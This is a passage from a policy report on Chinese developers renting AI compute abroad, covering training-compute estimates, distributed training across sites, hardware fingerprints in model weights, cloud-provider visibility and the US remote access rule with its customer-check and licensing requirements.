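The results are sensitive to the assumptions. At 30% utilisation, the smallest cluster needs 162 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's rated speed, could shorten the run considerably.

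Gregory Allen told the US House science committee that DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. A tenant with 2,400 of them could use that many hours in 48 days. At 40% utilisation, the training would total about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold. So a cluster the size of the one in the hard-drive case could produce a model like the one that alarmed Washington, although DeepSeek's figure excludes the experiments before the final run.

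At Allen's assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million in chip time and 10^26 about $140 million. A tenant with a few hundred servers can therefore exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a few months. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time takes about 3,000 servers, which makes the tenant much more conspicuous.

### Working on someone else's machines

Major changes are harder once the data is abroad, which is why the engineers in the hard-drive case prepared so carefully. Changing only the code is easy because a program is small enough to send in seconds. But if the team finds that a fifth of its data is faulty, it must send 16 terabytes again while paying for idle chips. The transfer takes a day and a half at 1 gigabit a second and two weeks at 100 megabits.

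Chinese law also limits what data can be sent abroad, as both sides in the ChinaTalk exchange agreed. The restriction probably matters less for the main training run, which relies heavily on public text, than for later stages that use customers' records and conversations.

A tenant can also lose its chips partway through training. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle ended its lease to Tencent after American officials objected, and that the remote access rule gives existing providers 90 days to obtain licences. The 2,400-chip cluster needs longer than that to reach 10^25 FLOP.

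Developers can limit the damage from an eviction by saving checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which training can resume. At 1 gigabit a second, a developer could send home the weights of a trillion-parameter model every night. To resume exactly where training stopped, the developer also needs the optimiser's records, which are running averages that guide each update. A checkpoint that includes them commonly takes 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, so this model's would be 12 to 16 terabytes and take 27 to 36 hours to send. An evicted developer would then lose a few days of training, but might need much longer to find another 2,400 chips.

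### Training across several sites

A developer who worries about losing access to a single cloud provider, or about a rule that applies only to large clusters, might rent several smaller clusters instead. The chips would then have to coordinate over long distances, which raises the 119-year problem.

Companies that build their own sites can link them with fibre to train a model across them, but a tenant who wants to stay inconspicuous can't commission such cables. Epoch AI modelled a training run on 10 gigawatts of chips at 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of cable. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process and less than a quarter of a second to synchronise, so training would take at most 5% longer. The links would have to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable, but the network would add less than 1% to the cost of construction.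 Nvidia has tested the idea on a smaller scale, with a 340-billion-parameter model and two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Such a tenant would need a training method that communicates less. The best known is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, *H*. It then works out how far its weights have moved. For *M* sites, the combined change is

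Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

where θ_start is the shared set of weights at the beginning of the round and θ_m is the set that site *m* has at the end. A second optimiser applies Δ to the shared weights, and the next round begins.

According to Epoch AI, Douillard and colleagues trained with up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the trillion-parameter example, exchanging every 500 steps reduces the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470 and the sending time from 119 years to about 87 days. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 cuts the sending time to 22 days. Later versions of the method send the model in pieces while the chips keep working, so most of the sending need not delay the run.

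*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest well-documented training run over ordinary internet connections, which trained a model of 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants each had at least eight Nvidia B200s. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. Training computation is commonly approximated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so this run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the European threshold.

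The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored lower, 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so it is a low standard for a 2026 model.

*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training an even larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over a 1-gigabit network. But a model's parameter count doesn't determine how much training it received, and Epoch AI's December 2025 list of the largest such runs by computation does not include this one.

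Sources disagree about how much efficiency a developer loses by training across several sites. Epoch AI interprets a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues as showing that training across eight sites instead of one takes 1.5 times as much computing to reach the same result. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), however, cites work by the same researchers to conclude that methods for training across sites can beat ordinary training in some settings and improve as models grow.

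The best controlled evidence favours training at a distance, though only at small scale. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team split training among eight groups of chips and matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The team also simulated tests with over a million chips to study hardware failures, but physically used only thousands. *Agora* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter model, trained over the internet on 500 billion tokens, with a centralised run on the same data. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't measure any quality lost to compression.

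A developer who split training across eight rented sites would therefore probably need between zero and 50% more computing. Eight clusters of 300 H100s would do the work of the single 2,400-chip cluster in 122 to 183 days, and no provider would host more than 38 servers.

Nobody has publicly trained a model near the frontier over the internet. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained this way used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest conventional ones. That computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubted that it would catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. A rich developer who can rent chips wouldn't have that problem. Epoch AI also expects frontier companies to prefer their own data centres, which are more efficient, but a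 company trying to avoid a rule may accept some inefficiency.

Changes in how developers train models also make the training easier to split. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones. Generating the attempts takes a large share of the chip time, and chips can do it with a copy of the model that is several updates old. The American company Prime Intellect used this approach on more than 800 machines to improve INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model.

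A training run can therefore fall outside a rule based on the number of chips at each site but within one based on total FLOP. Applying a total-FLOP rule, however, requires knowing that the sites are working on the same model, and each provider in the example would see only an eighth of the total. The American remote access rule includes a test for "linked data centers" that is meant to address this.

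### Marks in the finished model

Even if nobody saw the training happen, the model itself may contain evidence of the chips used. The previous section gave the conclusion of Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint...*, which Unemployment Labs published in November 2026. The analysis relies on the random numbers with which training begins.

Before training, software fills the model with pseudo-random values, whose sequence is determined by a starting number called a seed. To save time, the software divides this work among the chip's processor cores, and the number of cores affects which value ends up where. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, have 132 such cores. Among Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

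Training changes most of these values but leaves a few almost intact. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and core layout for ones that would reproduce those few. In a search that large, chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

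The physical tests are harder to explain away. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI của Trung Quốc* reports that a B300 chip reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not. A separate paper, *SeedPrints*, found that a model's random starting values also leave lasting biases in its predictions. This supports the idea that traces of those values survive training, but not the part of DePue's method that identifies the chip.

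Outside verification is still limited. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he does not name, confirmed the results. The code is public, but Soha reports that no outside group has fully repeated the physical tests.

Even if the match is right, it identifies only the chip that created the model's starting values, and the developer could have done the training on a different chip. Unemployment Labs treats training on Blackwell as likely but not proven. That seems fair, because a developer has little reason to set up a model on a scarce chip and then train it on a worse one. AMD hardware in an unusual configuration could also leave similar marks, though DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other models.

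The marks can't distinguish rented chips from smuggled ones, because a B200 has 148 cores whether it is in Johor or Inner Mongolia, and no matter who owns it. When DePue's analysis appeared, renting Blackwells abroad did not seem to be illegal for Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using...*. The marks alone therefore can't show whether a company broke the law.

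Other reports describe Chinese companies acquiring Nvidia chips as well as renting computing abroad. In February 2026 an American official said that DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official did not say how the government knew. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes a report that dealers let Nvidia or its partners install servers in Southeast Asia, then took them apart and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of this. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, the American government alleges that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds.

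The type of chip is weak evidence of whether a developer used rented chips or smuggled ones. The smugglers in The Decoder's account preferred eight-chip servers because they are easier to move. Four of DePue's six models match the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia mainly sells in 72-chip racks that are harder to smuggle, so renting is somewhat more plausible for these four. But one of them is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the American official placed its developer in Inner Mongolia.

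The size of the runs doesn't show whether the chips were rented abroad or smuggled either. Using the formula above and assuming 35% utilisation, Unemployment Labs estimates that each model needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months. Tenants could rent that many abroad. The same analysis cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells were going into Malaysian data centres for ByteDance alone. But 3,000 chips would fill only 375 eight-chip servers, and prosecutors have alleged smuggling on at least that scale.

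The method works only on models with published weights, and it can't distinguish an H800, which Nvidia could once sell to China, from an H100, which it could not. The newest such models from Alibaba and Tencent bear the marks of Hopper chips, the generation that includes both, which is consistent with training in China or in Malaysia. Developers can also avoid leaving these marks, for example by creating the starting values on another chip, and they don't have to disclose what hardware they used. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no recoverable sign of the training hardware for over 40% of the models it surveyed.

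An investigator needs to know a chip's location to tell renting from smuggling. Nvidia is reportedly developing a feature that would track the location of Blackwell and later chips. The feature could reveal that a server had moved from Johor to Inner Mongolia, but it would not reveal that a customer in Beijing was using a server still in Johor.

### What the provider can see

The cloud provider has better evidence than outside observers, and it can get much of it without reading the customer's data. It can calculate the maximum size of a run from its invoices alone. If a customer rents 2,400 H100s for 122 days, the chips can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit. The provider then knows that the customer could have passed 10^25 FLOP on those chips but not reached 10^26.

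A cloud provider can get some idea of the kind of work a customer is running from its network and power meters. In a conventional training run, all the servers calculate and exchange updates in step, so traffic inside the cluster and power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm. The developer также saves checkpoints at intervals, which sends large files to storage, but little data leaves the data center. Servers that answer users' questions work in smaller, independent groups, and their load varies with demand. Epoch AI likewise describes training loads as fairly predictable and inference and research loads as much more variable.

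What a provider can monitor depends on the contract. If its own software manages the servers, it may be able to read how busy each chip is, but if the customer controls the whole machine, it may have only network and power readings. A co-location landlord is left with electricity readings, but even these indicate how much hardware is running. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 300 such servers need up to about 3 megawatts, plus cooling.

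These signals can reveal a large, tightly coordinated job but show little about its purpose. A recommender system, which chooses the videos or products that people see, can also train on many chips at once. The American remote access rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommenders, according to ChinaTalk. A provider can't confirm from a power meter that a job is exempt, so it would have to inspect the customer's software or take the customer's word. The same goes for whether the customer is training a new model or extending an old one, and whether it holds a licence.

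In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate the model's attempts at tasks are running inference, so a training job may look like an ordinary chatbot service to a provider that hosts only those machines.

Splitting the run can also hide the connection between sites. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by Prime Intellect, each group of chips worked for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising. A cloud provider could notice this pattern in its outgoing traffic, but would not necessarily see where the updates went. The participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates through storage accounts at the internet company Cloudflare and never connected to one another directly. A provider in Johor hosting one of them would have seen a customer periodically uploading files to a common storage service, with no sign that other data centres were downloading them.

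## The American rule on remote access and its customer checks

Since 19 November 2026, anyone who sells advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States has had to find out who rents computing power there. The seller needs a licence if the data centre supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other countries on the American arms-embargo list, Country Group D:5. The requirement comes from BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote access rule. For most of the previous 17 years, BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export.

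### From "not an export" to a licence requirement

BIS first gave that advice in a January 2009 opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated hosted software similarly. Letting a foreigner run a program on an American server was not an export, as long as the foreigner could not download the program or receive its code.

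The next step was BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. It required a licence for advanced chips shipped anywhere in the world "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Commentators in the National Law Review point out that the rule did not expressly mention computing sold as a service. Many companies apparently took it to cover only chips that a Chinese company would buy or hold. BIS now argues that the words "for an entity" mean the rule covers more than that.

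In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to send advanced chips to almost any country, except for small orders. It also placed a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the remote access rule formally repeals it. American export law therefore no longer has a control written specifically for model weights, which are what a developer takes home from an offshore training job.

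BIS also published guidance in May 2025 that advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts more closely. For more than a year afterwards, companies were unsure which older requirements still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had restated some of them. BIS resolved part of this uncertainty on 31 May 2026 by confirming that the 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

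Congress was meanwhile considering whether to give BIS clearer powers over rentals. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had argued for. The bill would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export regulations, to foreign adversaries' use of American technology through cloud services. It had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed the new rule on 18 November. If it is not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

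BIS issued the remote access rule without waiting for the bill. Its announcement, BIS (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the departments disagreed about issuing the rule. The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but BIS may revise it after a comment period that ends on 19 January 2027.

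### What section 744.24 covers

The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers covered chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.

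Section 744.24 covers advanced AI chips, the computers and servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American export law also applies to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, such as Nvidia's, which are made in Taiwan. The regulations normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content. Section 744.24 removes that exemption for sellers who know of the restricted use, so they cannot avoid the rule by putting Nvidia chips into a Malaysian-built server.

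TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre passes the threshold with its 758th H100. The National Law Review gives these conversions for common hardware:

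| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. They would take about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. Training in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would halve these times.

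A tenant with 757 comparable chips, just below the American threshold, could still complete the 2,788,000 chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months. The threshold limits how much computing power companies can use at one time, but not how long they can use it. As a result, 750 H100s running for three years could perform almost 3 × 10^25 FLOP without triggering the section, while 800 H100s rented for a week would trigger it.

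The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low compared with earlier rules. The Diffusion Rule let each customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. The 10 megawatts in the May 2025 guidance would power about 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers, not counting cooling, whereas 95 of those servers reach the new threshold. Tencent's cancelled lease of about 100,000 chips from Oracle would have been more than 130 times the threshold even if the chips had been no faster than H100s.

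Section 744.24 covers more than training, although BIS says its aim is to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models. Computing that a Chinese company uses to run a finished chatbot also counts toward the threshold. WilmerHale reads the rule as adding together the computing of all covered companies at a site, so ten Chinese tenants with 80 H100s each would take an operator past the threshold.

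An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing among several of its own sites. The rule adds up access across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". Sites can qualify as linked through a digital connection alone. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping computing for D:5 customers separate from the rest.

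The definition is harder to apply when the customer links the clusters. The previous section described a developer who splits a training run among eight clusters of 300 H100s each. Each cluster has about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, and together they total 38 million. If one company operated and pooled all eight, they would clearly count together. If the developer rented them from eight unrelated companies and joined them with its own software, they might still meet the definition, but no operator or chip seller would necessarily know it.

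### Owners, intermediaries and later changes

Under the ultimate-parent test, a Beijing company's subsidiary is a covered customer even if the subsidiary that signs the contract is in Singapore or Ireland. The State Department decides which countries are under an arms embargo, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries whose companies the rule covers. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

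The rule expects customer checks that go further than its licence test. They must establish whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS included this to stop companies escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight conclude that BIS is taking a broad view of what makes a company an ultimate parent, counting control as well as ownership. On that view, a developer in Shenzhen could sell its majority stake in a Singaporean company and still count as its ultimate parent if it kept control.

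In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by declining to draw an obvious conclusion. The rule also lets BIS remove any doubt by telling a company in writing that particular shipments need a licence.

The rule can apply even when the tenant has no Chinese owner. Under the preamble, the words "to or for" also cover a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in such training or provides models to one. An Irish company that rented 1,000 H100s in Johor to build a model for a Chinese retailer could therefore bring the data centre within the rule. The operator would have to ask about its customer's customers to find this out. The passage that Holland & Knight quote leaves unclear whether publishing a model's weights, which anyone in China could then download, counts as providing the model to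 a Chinese company.

The rule also applies to chips that left the United States years ago. If a data centre starts using installed chips to supply covered companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", and whoever makes it needs permission, even an operator that had no part in importing the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that sellers who ship without a licence must now warn the recipient about this requirement.

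Data centres that were already supplying covered companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough. BIS decides applications case by case, and companies must apply unless BIS provides a general exception. An operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions".

### The two layers of customer checks

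Under section 744.24, BIS gets information about tenants through the companies that sell chips. The data centre checks its customers, and the seller obtains the results and keeps them in case BIS asks. The seller doesn't have to interview the tenants itself, but it must have enough information to show that it did not know of a restricted use.

If the data centre refuses to provide the information, or can't, the seller is presumed to have knowledge and must resolve the doubt before shipping or apply for a licence. A seller that knew nothing about its customer's tenants used to be fairly safe, but now that lack of information can itself create the need for a licence.

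In this invented example, Selat Compute is a Malaysian-owned operator with 2,000 H100s in a data centre in Johor. One of its tenants, Orchard Models of Singapore, has rented 900 of them since early 2026. Orchard's parent company is in Hangzhou. In December 2026, Selat orders 50 more servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan, intending to rent them to a hospital group in Kuala Lumpur.

The manufacturer asks for Selat's customer checks. Selat has Orchard's Singaporean registration and the names of its directors, but no record of who owns it, so it asks Orchard and learns about the parent in Hangzhou. Orchard's 900 chips come to 14.2 million TPP. The manufacturer now knows its servers are going to a data centre above the threshold, and it needs a licence under section 744.24 even though only the hospitals will use those servers. Jones Day summarise the requirement more narrowly, as covering items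 that will themselves provide the restricted access. But the wording that the National Law Review quotes is about what the data centre provides and doesn't distinguish between the servers inside it.

Selat must also deal with Orchard's existing lease. It can end the lease, apply for a licence and hope to receive it by 17 February, or reduce Orchard to 757 chips, as long as no other tenant has a Chinese parent. With the reduction, Orchard would lose about a sixth of its computing power but could go on training.

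Suppose instead that Orchard had 700 chips when the rule took effect and asks for another 200 in March 2027. The extra chips are already in the building, and Selat only has to change a setting in its software. BIS would still treat the change as a transfer, and Selat itself would need the licence.

The presumption about silence matters most if Orchard belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands and refuses to say who ultimately owns it. Selat can't complete its checks, so the manufacturer can't show that it lacks knowledge. Selat may then lose its new servers, so it has a commercial reason to press Orchard for an answer or find another tenant. In the hard-drive case of 2025, the data centre's operator proposed putting the lease in the name of a Malaysian company to attract less scrutiny. An operator that tried this now would have to keep the real owner out of the records it gives its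 supplier.

This pressure depends on Selat wanting more chips. If it had already bought all it needed, no manufacturer would ask for its customer records, and BIS would have to rely on Selat to recognise that its lease required a licence. BIS could still punish Selat afterwards by cutting off its supply, as it did to Megaspeed and six other companies four days after the rule took effect, but it would first have to find out about the tenant some other way.

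### The licence requirement for five countries

Selat's manufacturer would need a licence in any case, because the data centre is in Malaysia. A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or moved within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. The four Southeast Asian countries had regularly been among the ten largest importers of AI chips, and BIS considers the risk of diversion in all five countries unacceptable. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

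BIS will consider these applications case by case, weighing American national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work and how far its government cooperates on enforcement. Most licence exceptions are unavailable, according to another short commentary in the National Law Review (2026).

The requirement does not apply when the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS monthly reports that identify the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the product, its TPP and the quantity. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Johor without a licence for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one. Section 744.24 has no such exemption, so if the American company rents 758 H100s in Johor to Chinese companies, the end-use rule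 applies to it as it does to Selat.

BIS also threatens consequences for governments that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on imports from their countries and new licence requirements for chips. Malaysia has no law against renting chips to Chinese companies, but these threats give its government a reason to act.

Holland & Knight list the United Arab Emirates as a sixth country, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain pre-approved companies. BIS's summary of the rule names only five, and so do WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster and Jones Day. The accounts may be compatible, because Morrison Foerster report that the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, D:1, D:4 and D:5, and the Emirates are in group D:4. On that reading, the rule restores an old licence requirement for the Emirates and adds the exception for pre-approved companies.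 It is safer to describe the five countries as newly covered and the Emirates as a special case.

### Data centres in America and recommender systems

Section 744.24 is intended to keep Chinese developers away from American-designed chips, but it leaves out chips in the United States, which has more of them than any other country. This is its largest gap. The section applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. By its terms, it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents 100,000 chips in Texas, whereas 758 H100s in Johor can require a licence. The gap may be less dangerous than it looks, because American authorities can reach a provider in Texas more easily than one abroad. A separate proposal from 2024 would also have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers.

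BIS deliberately exempted commercial recommender systems. Large Chinese internet companies need many chips for these systems, and BIS does not think the systems threaten national security as much as advanced models do. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users, and it must not generate new content. Anyone who relies on the exemption must report the arrangement to BIS.

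The word "exclusively" makes the exemption narrow as written. A cluster that ranked videos during the day and trained a language model at night would not qualify, though its operator might not notice the training.

Lawyers also describe the exemption's scope differently. Holland & Knight say it applies to computing that a data centre supplies exclusively for recommenders, which suggests that an operator could leave the chips used for them out of its total. WilmerHale say it applies when the data centre provides computing power only for a recommender. On that reading, one Chinese tenant's small language-model project might remove the exemption for another tenant in the same data centre. BIS could settle the point when it revises the rule.

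### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over the movement of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that this power extends to a foreign company's sale of computing time. As evidence, the firm notes that BIS had asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority.

BIS's position is strongest when someone is about to ship a chip. The agency has long been able to license exports according to what the buyer will do with the item, as section 744.24 does. The seller in Taiwan needs a licence because it is sending a server to a place with a restricted use, so the rule doesn't depend on treating renting as an export. Wiley likewise concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 and 2014 advice without entirely overturning it.

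The argument is weaker for chips already in place. BIS can point to its regulations, which treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. That covers the hypothetical tenant who asks for 200 more chips. It applies less clearly to a lease that began before the rule and hasn't changed since, because nobody has shipped anything or put the chips to a new use. WilmerHale notes that BIS requires existing providers to obtain a licence within 90 days but doesn't identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. BIS also doesn't define the "significant" amount of computing that triggers the duty, though it seems to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

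A good legal argument may not help an operator in Johor much. The stated penalty for ignoring the deadline is a restriction on future exports, and BIS can refuse to license new chips for Malaysia without first proving that the old lease was unlawful. A court case could matter more to an American cloud provider with a large Chinese customer, or to a company that BIS accuses over past rentals.

### Whether past rentals were already unlawful

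BIS argues that some of these rentals broke the law long before November 2026. According to the preamble to the rule, the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule were never limited to shipments to Chinese companies. BIS says they also covered chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly, and chips for a data centre where a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it had more than half of the total computing. BIS advises companies that violated this requirement to report themselves.

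There is a reasonable case for this reading, because "for" is broader than "to". If a Malaysian company buys 2,000 chips because a Chinese developer has already agreed to rent them all, it is natural to say the company bought them for the developer. The old advice on cloud computing doesn't directly contradict this, because it concerned the sale of computing time, not the earlier shipment of the chips. The argument best fits those operators that had found their Chinese tenants before ordering any hardware.

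The argument against BIS's position is that companies had little reason to expect it. For years the agency had told the industry that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity. It then supported a bill to extend them to remote access, and in 2025 it said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have curbed the supply of such services to China. The wording BIS relies on in the 2023 rule also does not include the 50% figure. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier rentals "significant but contestable", and the National Law Review commentators treat the position as retroactive.

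An operator has to check both tests, because the older one is based on a Chinese company's share of the data centre and section 744.24 is based on the amount of computing. Orchard's 900 chips pass the older test because they are 45% of Selat's 2,000, but they fail the new one. A Chinese tenant with 400 H100s in a hall of 600 is well below the new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP but has two thirds of the computing, so BIS could regard the original shipment as a violation. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, from Tom's Hardware, also describes Nvidia's 51% instruction. An operator that applied this instruction at every site would stay clear of the older test but could still be far above the new threshold.

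The dispute affects how much operators will tell BIS. A company that applies for a licence for an existing Chinese tenant must disclose the lease, and if the tenant uses more than half of the site, the application may also be evidence of an earlier violation. Some operators may therefore prefer to end the lease without telling BIS.

### A developer from outside Group D:5

The customer checks are meant to find owners or controllers in Macau and the D:5 countries, and intermediaries who work for companies there. An American or European developer usually has neither. Suppose Germany requires a licence for large training runs, and a German company rents 1,000 of Selat's H100s to train a model without one. The chips total 15.8 million TPP, about a third above the threshold, but none of it counts because the company's ultimate parent is in Germany. Selat records the ownership and the manufacturer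 keeps a copy, but neither finds anything that requires a licence under section 744.24.

The German company could attract attention if it supplied models to Chinese businesses or had a Chinese investor with some control over it. Selat's supplier would also need a licence to send new chips to Malaysia, which would give BIS a chance to ask about the tenant. But BIS would consider American security and the risk of diversion. If the German company rented from an American cloud provider in Johor, the supplier would only have to file monthly reports. Section 744.24 does not require anyone to record the size of the German company's planned training run, or whether the company has permission at home to carry it out.

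## Estimates of how much is rented and what the rule will change

How much the remote access rule limits Chinese developers depends on how much computing power they rent abroad, and that figure is not public. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, Aqib Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August a US agency was still studying how the rentals worked.

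Zakaria's own estimate was about 1 million H100-equivalents. In May, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimated between 670,000 and 9 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated 1 million for 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews, which relied on the South China Morning Post. In November, ChinaTalk published a new model with an estimate of roughly 1.2 million.

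| Estimate | Rented, in H100-equivalents | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6 to 1.8 million) | 2.8 million | 37% |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million | – | – |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | about 6 million | about 20% |
| Institute for Progress, for 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

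The November total of 6 million is calculated from ChinaTalk's share of a fifth, assuming that nearly all the rented chips are in large clusters. Apart from King's upper bound, the estimates for 2026 are fairly close on the amount rented. They differ much more on how many chips China has altogether.

### Counting chips from the supply side

Zakaria made a supply-side count, which adds up the chips a country gets by every route. He counted 460,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had bought legally from foreign suppliers, 452,000 that smugglers had brought in, 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers and 1,026,000 that Chinese companies rented abroad. He called the rental figure "the mother of all uncertainties" and trusted the figure for legal purchases most, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

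He estimated the rental figure with a Monte Carlo simulation. The researcher gives each unknown quantity a range of plausible values and specifies how likely each value is. A computer then picks one value for each quantity, adds them up and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle result is the estimate, and the spread of results shows how uncertain it is.

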